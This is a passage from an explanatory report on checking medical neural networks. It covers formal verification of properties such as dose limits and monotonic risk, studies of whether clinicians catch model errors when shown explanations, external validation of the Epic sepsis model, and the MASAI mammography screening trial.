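| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Large photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The aircraft networks were also the test case for Reluplex. Verifying one of their properties originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds.

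The 94% doesn't measure the chance of success on a hospital's network, because people proposed these problems to suit the verifiers, sometimes by simplifying a network or removing problems that were too easy. Some problems for the largest network let only one pixel change. The vision transformers classify about 60% of their small photographs correctly. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, whereas ViT-Base/16, which Muhumuza and Kalenzi studied on chest X-rays, has 144 heads in total.

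Developers can train networks in ways that make proofs easier, but this can reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to give the same answer when every pixel changes slightly. On small photographs in ten classes, one network was right 84% of the time. For 66% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer was right and would stay right if each pixel changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. A network trained to withstand 8 steps was right 57% of the time, with proofs for 35%.

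Verifiers are software and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers had a language model write most of it in two months. Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers run networks with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require verifiers to output their proofs so a separate program can check them.

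### Small changes to scans and messages

The most common specification requires that the network's answer for a given image stay the same under any change below a certain size. This is hard to verify for medical scans because they have so many pixels. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *NNV3* that exact verification fails for networks that label every pixel of a large image. For networks that label lung X-rays this way, their tool runs the network on a sample of altered images and calculates a range that will contain the output with a stated probability. This works for a network of any size, but it lacks the main advantage of a proof, because a rare alteration that breaks the rule may never appear in the sample.

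Proofs about medical text exist for very small networks. One set of 1,080 competition problems concerns two classifiers with 128 hidden nodes each, one of them trained on medical questions to chatbots. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. A problem is built by rephrasing a sentence in many ways and drawing the smallest box around the resulting points. A verifier must then prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Such a classifier could screen dangerous questions before they reach a chatbot. But the proof does not cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers, and a patient's own wording could land outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

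### Risk that must rise with a worsening value

Rules about laboratory values are easier to write, because each value is a named input. The rule that a higher lactate, with everything else equal, never lowers the predicted risk of death becomes

$$f(x)\le f(x')\quad\text{whenever } x' \text{ differs from } x \text{ only in having a higher lactate}.$$

Training on patient records does not guarantee that a model follows such rules. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) describes a score sheet that rated patients with a coma score of 3, the deepest coma, as less likely to die than those with a score of 6. This pattern was in the records but contradicted medical knowledge, so the researchers added a constraint to prevent it. In *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023), an additive model built from small neural networks and trained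 on 299 patients with heart failure incorrectly associated diabetes with lower risk.

A reader can spot this fault on a score sheet, but finding it in an ordinary network takes a verifier. Developers can avoid that search by making the fault impossible. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, restrict a network's weights so that its output can never fall as a chosen input rises. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) doesn't restrict the network's design. Developers using its method penalise such falls during training, then try to prove that the network obeys the rule. If the proof fails, they repeat the training with a larger penalty until it succeeds. A third approach, according to the overview in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), alternates between training and verification and uses the counterexamples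 to repair the network.

These guarantees are useful but narrow. Many laboratory values have no single worsening direction; potassium, for example, is dangerous when it is too high or too low. A proof about the lactate value also does not cover whether anyone measured it, which may be a separate input. In the pneumonia records, patients whose blood urea nobody had measured got a lower predicted risk, and a rule about the urea value would not have exposed that.

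### A limit on antibiotic doses

The most complete medical example is a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much of the drug in the blood can damage the kidneys. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained the network, which has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes, to choose a dose every 12 hours from the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They wanted to prove that its doses would never push the concentration above a safe limit, however long the treatment lasted.

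A verifier can check one dose but not an endless series, so the researchers divided the work:

1. They used a standard model of how the body absorbs and clears a drug to calculate $K$, the highest rise in concentration that one unit of the drug can cause.
2. They used a network verifier, Marabou, to prove that for every patient in the specification,

$$c+K\cdot\text{dose}\le C_{\text{safe}},$$

where $c$ is the concentration just before the dose and $C_{\text{safe}}$ is the limit.

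3. They used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, to prove that if every dose satisfies this inequality, the concentration never exceeds the limit.

If the limit is 40 and the current concentration is 30, the next dose may add at most 10 at its peak. The drug from earlier doses is already declining by then, so the total cannot exceed 40. The same argument applies to every later dose, provided each dose peaks before the next is due.

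The specification covers ages 18 to 89, weights from 50 to 100 kg, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre.

The proof relies on a model of the body that is much simpler than a real patient's body. Sirman and colleagues assume that patients swallow the drug, but the gut absorbs very little vancomycin, so doctors treat severe infections by injecting it into a vein. $K$ also depends on how quickly a patient clears the drug, so the value used in the proof becomes wrong if the kidneys begin to fail during treatment.

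The definition of the total concentration also leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start, because it adds up only the doses that the network has given. The theorem therefore bounds the true concentration only for patients who start with none of the drug. Adding the missing amount should be simple, because that amount only declines. But Rocq checks only whether a conclusion follows from the definitions, so somebody with medical knowledge has to check that they describe the patient.

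The rule also doesn't require the treatment to work. A network that always gave a negligible dose would satisfy it while the infection spread. The researchers trained their network on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them, because they wanted only to demonstrate the proof.

For a rule like this, a hospital may not need to verify the network. A short program could reduce any excessive dose to the largest one that satisfies the inequality, which would give the same guarantee for a network of any size. *GlucOS* (2024), a system for automated insulin delivery, also concentrates its proofs outside the network. Machine learning can influence the dose, but the developers used formal methods to prove that the software delivering the insulin is correct. No similar program can correct a diagnosis, because it would need the right diagnosis already.

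### Rules that nobody can write down

A hospital most wants proof that a pneumonia network gives a high risk whenever the X-ray shows pneumonia. A verifier can check this rule only if it is stated in terms of pixels, and "this X-ray shows pneumonia" has no such definition. A formula that could identify exactly those X-rays from their pixels would make the diagnosis itself, so the network would be unnecessary.

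Proofs about small changes avoid the problem by starting from an X-ray whose diagnosis is already known. But another patient's X-ray, or the same patient's from another scanner, differs by far more than a few brightness levels per pixel, so the proof does not cover it. A network that relies on a hospital's text marker could also pass, because such small changes would leave the marker legible.

A tester who suspects that the marker affects the prediction can write a better specification. It would require that, for one X-ray, the predicted risk move by no more than 0.1 whatever the values of the pixels in the marker's corner. A proof would cover every possible marker in that corner, while a counterfactual test covers only the few that are tried. But each proof would apply to only one X-ray. Extending the rule to every possible grid of pixels would include endless images of random noise, and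 a network might break the rule on those while following it on every real patient's X-ray.

One way to define a realistic set of images is to generate them with another neural network. In one group of competition problems, a generator produces the view from a car with another vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates that distance from the image. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the given distance. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, which makes proofs more feasible. For pneumonia, the proof would cover the X-rays that a generator can produce, which may differ from real ones. The image editor that Cooke's team tested often added an enlarged heart when told to make a different change.

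A concept bottleneck allows medical rules to be written in terms of findings, such as "if the consolidation score is above 0.9, the risk of pneumonia is above 50%". A verifier could prove that the step from findings to diagnosis obeys this rule. The step from pixels to findings would remain unproved, because there is no formula for consolidation either.

### Shorter proofs from knowing the mechanism

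Verifiers usually don't use any information about how a network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether understanding the mechanism makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They proved a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs, a much broader claim than stability around one image.

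The researchers found that these networks attend far more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that is right on certain simpler inputs must also be right on mixtures of them. For the input 12, 40, 7, 25, the researchers need only check inputs that keep the largest and last numbers and repeat one value in the other positions, such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25. If the network returns 40 for all of these, it also returns 40 for the original.

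| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

Using a partial understanding of the network made the proof about four million times shorter and weakened the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The shortest proof weakened it much more, because it replaced parts of the network with simplified versions and had to assume the worst-case error from doing so. Among proofs of this kind, the guarantee was stronger for networks that the simplified version matched more closely. The strength of the guarantee can therefore measure how faithful an explanation is, without anyone judging whether it sounds plausible. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites later studies by Wu's and Jaburi's teams,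 treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity.

Gross and colleagues identify small unexplained errors as the main obstacle to larger networks. When they simplified several parts of a network separately, each error was small. But a proof must allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, and this worst-case total was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up in practice. Their transformers had a single layer, so the problem could be much worse in a medical network with dozens of layers.

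The method also needs a formula for the right answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for diagnosing pneumonia. If developers instead used the diagnoses recorded for a fixed collection of X-rays, they wouldn't need a proof, because they could find the network's exact accuracy on that collection by running it on every X-ray and counting the errors.

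## Whether clinicians catch errors when shown explanations

No verifier can prove that a network recognises pneumonia, because nobody can define pneumonia in pixels. Doctors can recognise it, so a common safety argument leaves the checking to them. If a network shows its reasons with each prediction, the argument goes, the doctor will see when the reasons are bad and reject the prediction. Four things have to happen for this to work:

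1. The explanation is faithful to what the network computed.
2. The fault is visible in the explanation.
3. The doctor notices the fault.
4. The doctor rejects the prediction and makes a better decision.

The chance of catching an error in this way is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

$$P(\text{caught})=P(\text{faithful})\times P(\text{visible})\times P(\text{noticed})\times P(\text{acted on}).$$

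If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, doctors catch only 41% of errors using explanations, and they might have caught some of those anyway by examining the patient. As earlier sections described, heat maps and written reasoning often don't faithfully reflect how the model reached its prediction. Experiments with clinicians mainly test whether they notice a fault and act on it.

### Accuracy, trust and error detection

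Most experiments measure clinicians' average accuracy or their trust in the model. Either can improve while clinicians get worse at catching errors. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 patients, and that doctors find the right diagnosis whenever they reject a wrong prediction but get it wrong whenever they reject a right one. If explanations lead them to accept five more of the right predictions and three more of the wrong ones, they diagnose two more patients correctly overall but catch three fewer of the model's errors.

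| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 72 of 90 | 85 of 90 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Correct final diagnoses | 77 | 87 |

The explanations lead doctors to follow the model more often. Because the model is usually right, this raises their accuracy by ten percentage points, but they miss eight of its errors instead of five. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answers automation bias, or over-reliance. To be useful for verification, explanations must help doctors reject more wrong predictions without also rejecting many more right ones.

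Few researchers have measured whether clinicians catch more errors when shown explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations in medical imaging. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and improved diagnostic decisions in 23 of 34. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including deliberately wrong predictions. Explanations were beneficial in two of those, harmful in two, had no effect in one and had mixed results in one.

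### Heat maps from deliberately biased models

The best-known trial of whether explanations help clinicians spot a faulty model appeared in *JAMA* in 2023. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they assessed three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. Two cases came without AI, to measure baseline accuracy, and six came with a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

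Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations were heat maps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Someone who knew how to read the maps could therefore have seen the fault.

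The clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table adds the changes from that baseline, as reported by McKnight's Senior Living, a trade news site.

| Predictions | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The difference was not statistically significant, so the heat maps recovered at most a small part of the loss. Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research* quotes the researchers as concluding that the explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models". The accuracy figures alone do not show whether clinicians missed the bias or noticed it and followed the predictions anyway.

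These heat maps were hard to interpret. A map can highlight bone without showing that the model is using bone density to estimate the patient's age. The same kind of fault is easier to see when the input has a name. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many recorded variables. A closer look showed that a strong predictor of imminent death was a priest's visit, which clearly reflects what staff and family already expect.

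Clearer heat maps may not be enough to help clinicians catch errors. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. The researchers designed the explanations by hand instead of computing them from a network. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details made the radiologists rely less on wrong suggestions.

### When trust falls but errors still spread

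Clinicians can lose trust in a model and still follow its mistakes. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues tested 94 radiographers and radiography students with a model that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands. Participants first judged the images without AI help, then saw a heat map, and then the model's diagnosis with its stated confidence.

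| | Images alone | After the heat map | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model was right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The heat map did not help when the model was right, and when the model was wrong, participants' accuracy fell slightly, but not statistically significantly, after they saw it. The heat map did significantly lower accuracy on examinations that showed an injury or disease. When the model was wrong, students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% by the end, a larger drop than among qualified radiographers.

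Average trust fell by 0.7 points on a scale of 0 to 5 in both groups. This was a reasonable response to a model that was wrong almost half the time, but the wrong diagnoses still influenced participants. Each participant saw only three examinations, often on a phone, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to hospital work.

### A chain of thought compared with a bare diagnosis

A doctor can check more in written reasoning than in a heat map. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a randomised experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases. One group worked without GPT-4. The others saw its answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

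| What radiologists received | Cases GPT-4 got right | Accuracy gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 13 of 20 | 2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying text was correct. For the list, the figures refer to the diagnosis listed first.

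The chain of thought produced the largest gain in accuracy and the only statistically significant one. The researchers attribute this gain to doctors spotting GPT-4's errors more easily. Their figures support this when the chain of thought is compared with the list, but not with the bare diagnosis, because radiologists who saw a chain of thought followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation.

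The advantage over the bare diagnosis must therefore have come mostly from something else. GPT-4 was right about one more case when it wrote a chain of thought, and radiologists who saw the chain of thought followed GPT-4's correct diagnoses slightly more often. They still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But the chain of thought made no significant difference in an analysis limited to cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

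Another result suggests that radiologists were not using the reasoning to check the diagnosis. When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the chain of thought was also correct and 94.0% of the time if it was not. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the scan and ignored the reasoning. That would be sensible for treating the patient, but it would leave errors in the reasoning unchallenged.

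The list of five diagnoses did worst, perhaps because it looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of others. Yet the right diagnosis appeared further down the list in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong. These comparisons are rough because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format. In the chain-of-thought format, it gave only four wrong diagnoses, which 23 radiologists assessed.

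### Predictions help more than the heat maps added to them

In several studies, clinicians benefited from a model's prediction but gained little more from its explanation. In one, which Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed 25 brain MRI scans under three conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps amounts to about seven of 875 readings and was not statistically significant. When an explanation prompted a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

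More detailed explanations can make clinicians less accurate. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, the researchers started with the model's prediction and added its confidence, then a map of the tumour's location, then a more detailed map. The clinicians were less accurate with the added detail than with the prediction alone. They also found the detailed explanations harder to understand, and their trust did not change.

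Results can also change outside an experiment. Researchers gave 45 emergency doctors predictions and Grad-CAM heat maps for chest X-rays during routine work with possible COVID-19 patients. The model was highly accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. Explanations cannot prevent errors if doctors ignore the whole system, though ignoring it would also protect them from its mistakes.

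### Unsafe doses in intensive care

The right dose of a drug is often uncertain even after treatment, whereas doctors can check a diagnosis against a later test result. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Seeing an AI recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed without it. When the recommendation came with an explanation of which patient data mattered most, the shift was 85 ml an hour, so the explanation had no extra influence. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness were unrelated to how closely they followed the advice.

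That experiment measured influence rather than error detection, because it did not include deliberately unsafe advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite two earlier studies that tested bad advice. In one, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In the other, explanations did not protect doctors from intentionally poor recommendations for psychiatric drugs.

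The same team then used eye tracking to find out what doctors look at when advice is dangerous. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse and a monitor. The doctors chose their doses, saw a safe or unsafe recommendation beside four explanations, and could then change their minds. The researchers calculated the influence of the advice as

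$$\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{first dose}}{\text{recommended dose}-\text{first dose}}.$$

A doctor scores 0 for ignoring the advice and 1 for adopting it. One who first chose 100 ml an hour, saw a recommendation of 300 and settled on 150 would score 0.25.

The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the additional looks were at the recommendation itself. The average for each explanation rose only from 75 to 94, a difference the study was too small to distinguish from chance. There was no clear link between how much doctors looked at the screen and how much the advice influenced them.

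The doctors' final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.04 for the safe ones. This suggests that they often recognised a dangerous dose from the number alone. Intensive-care doctors know what a normal dose looks like, so they can reject an extreme one without knowing the model's reasons. A dose that is wrong for a particular patient but within the usual range would be a harder test. The final fluid doses were about equally far from the safe and unsafe recommendations.

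### Shuffled explanations for insulin doses

Doctors can also receive good advice with a bad explanation. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, with eight clinicians and a network that recommends insulin doses. In the main experiment, which covered 40 cases, they compared each clinician's doses with those chosen by three specialists.

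| What clinicians saw | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's data only | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Data and AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Data, AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Adding the explanation significantly raised clinicians' confidence, but the accuracy gain over showing the AI dose alone was not statistically significant. The junior clinicians accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy.

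In ten further cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that each factor appeared with another factor's effect. Specialists checked that none of the shuffled explanations made medical sense, even in rare cases, and nobody told the clinicians about the change. With shuffled explanations, the system helped clinicians less and sometimes made them do worse, especially junior clinicians. If the clinicians had noticed and ignored the nonsense, they should have done about as well as with the AI dose alone.

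However, He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence. A clinician who became less sure of the dose after reading a nonsensical explanation would lose points, even though the safety argument depends on such explanations raising doubt. Separate results for accuracy and confidence would show whether the explanations misled the clinicians or made them suspicious.

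The unshuffled explanations may have concealed faults in the network for another reason. Three specialists repeatedly reviewed the explanation method, and the developers added constraints until its output agreed with medical common sense. Specialists then judged 74.3% of the listed factors fully correct, up from 52.5%. But the constraints changed only the explanations, not the network. One of them reduced the emphasis on missing records. In the pneumonia data, a missing blood urea result lowered the predicted risk, and a doctor could see this fault because the additive model displayed it. In an insulin network, a constraint that played down missing records could conceal the same fault while making the explanations look more sensible.

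### Explanations that helped

In the 2026 review, the two studies that found a safety benefit both gave doctors something to compare. One showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of a heat map. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, mainly among specialists, and the clinicians did not become complacent. The other showed 10 clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis. They were more accurate and better at judging when to trust the system than clinicians who saw a single prediction.

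Showing doctors similar cases and opposing arguments may work because it makes them think about the alternatives. It could do this even if the cases and arguments had nothing to do with how the network reached its prediction. If so, these methods can protect patients from some errors, but they do not verify the network's reasoning.

Explanations based on medical concepts have also had some success. Seven radiologists reading prostate MRI scans understood and trusted a system that gave such explanations, and they scored the scans more accurately with it. In a separate study of the same task, ten radiologists found attribution maps hard to understand and of no clinical use. But concept-based explanations do not reliably protect against errors. In a study of six clinicians, concept scores and prototypes made the clinicians more confident in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

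Ud Din and colleagues find the evidence most consistent for example-based explanations, partly because of a large experiment with 118 participants, in which counterfactual images led to more trust and satisfaction than two kinds of heat map. However, the participants were not medical experts, and higher trust does not show that they would have caught a wrong prediction.

The evidence as a whole is weak. The review rates only eight studies at low risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and 31 at high risk (a total of 52, although it counts 51 studies). In 33 of the 51 studies, ten or fewer clinicians took part. Several of the eight low-risk studies mainly asked people for their opinions, which can mislead. In one, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood the output better than they did. The low-risk studies that report diagnostic results are those of the neurosurgeons, the breast cancer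 clinicians and the emergency doctors, and none shows a clear benefit from explanations.

A doctor using a model during a shift also sees too few cases to spot some faults. Suppose a model reports pneumonia in everyone over 80. Many of those patients will have pneumonia, and a heatmap that highlights the bones in a single X-ray may look like noise. A tester who compares 200 X-rays before release can see that the model's output changes with age, and can then confirm the fault by altering the images.

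## Verifying a network by its results: outside hospitals, trials and monitoring

A hospital can also test a network by comparing its predictions with what happens to patients, without looking inside the network or reading any explanation. Ideally, this testing has five stages, each closer to everyday care than the last.

| Stage | Patients | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Patients the developers set aside before training | Whether the network has only memorised its training patients |
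| External validation | Patients from other hospitals or periods | Whether its ranking and stated risks carry over |
| Silent running | Current patients, with predictions hidden from staff | Whether inputs arrive in time, and how many alerts there would be |
| Randomised trial | Patients assigned by chance to care with or without the network | Whether using the network improves care |
| Monitoring | Everyone treated after release | Whether performance changes |

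Held-out patients usually come from the same hospitals as the training patients, so a network that relies on a shortcut, such as a scanner's mark, can do well on both. External validation can expose the shortcut if it doesn't work at the outside hospital. But held-out testing and external validation both use old records, where a blood result may appear to have been available earlier than it was. In silent running, the network makes predictions for current patients but nobody acts on them. This shows testers what data the network receives at the moment of prediction, and it keeps the predictions from changing the outcomes used to judge them.

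None of these three stages shows whether patients benefit. An accurate warning does not help the patient if it comes after the doctor has acted or if the doctor ignores it. A randomised trial tests the network together with the people who use it.

### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

External validation revealed weaknesses in a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals were already using. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released the model in 2018. Its first version is a logistic regression and its second combines many decision trees, so neither is a neural network. The model is proprietary, but testing by results doesn't require its formula and works the same way for any model, including a neural network.

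*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The model rescored each patient every 15 minutes. The hospital displayed alerts on only a few units, so the model ran without alerting staff about most patients.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. With an alert at any score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight to find one case. An alert could have made the most difference for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, but the model identified only 183 of them, or one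 for every 38 patients it flagged.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and discarded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Because the patients also differed, the study can't show how much of the gap came from timing alone.

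A later Michigan study tested the timing more strictly by using only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the model was then no more accurate than a coin toss. The invented sepsis network that relied on blood cultures had the same flaw. The researchers found it in the real model without reading the formula, but they had to suspect it first, because the flaw would have raised the model's measured accuracy in an ordinary test that counted every score.

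Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUROCs for the first version ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. One external validation therefore can't establish how well a model will do at another hospital.

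### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. For comparison, the study set the threshold at each site to find 60% of sepsis cases.

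| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It also kept most of its accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, so it seems to rely much less on clinicians' suspicions. But a hospital can't rely on another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have found fewer than 60% of its cases.

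These figures count each visit once, but staff see many scores during a visit. Only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold came within four hours of the onset of sepsis, so most were false alarms in the short term.

Running the model on live data also showed that its scores are unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, so Epic recommends ignoring them. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour and without a blood count, and Wong and colleagues had to exclude them from the reported AUROC.

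The study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated counts as not having it. If the model also missed that patient, the study would count its prediction as correct. No statistical method can remove this problem. The study was also not designed to show whether the model saves lives.

As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

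### A randomised trial in breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial there tested whether a neural network, used during screening, could safely decide which mammograms need only one radiologist.

In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a computer randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported or standard reading after her mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial deep-learning system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were about a tenth of the total. The system also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or above, and radiologists saw these marks after first reading the images without them. Before each session,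 radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

The researchers planned a safety check after the first 80,000 women. The AI group's detection rate had to be above 3 cancers per 1,000 women, and it was 6.1.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. They include cancers that screening missed and cancers that grew quickly afterwards. The table takes its screening results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), its final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and its interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer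 screening*.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The ratio of interval cancer rates, with AI support versus without, was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met this standard. AI support also reduced the number of readings by 44%.

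Lund University's headline for the result, "Fewer missed cancer cases", overstates the evidence. The true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* puts this range at 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more per 1,000 women. Interval cancers in the AI group were also less often large or of an aggressive type, but the researchers report this only as a descriptive finding.

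Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, was statistically significantly higher with AI (338 of 420) than without it (262 of 355). Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors had diagnosed 65 more in the AI group by the end of follow-up. Some of the additional cancers probably had counterparts in the standard group that would be diagnosed later, and finding these early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and Lång and colleagues name such overdiagnosis as a possible side effect to investigate. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity, so the 76 additional cancers found at screening can't all be counted as a benefit.

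### What MASAI leaves unknown

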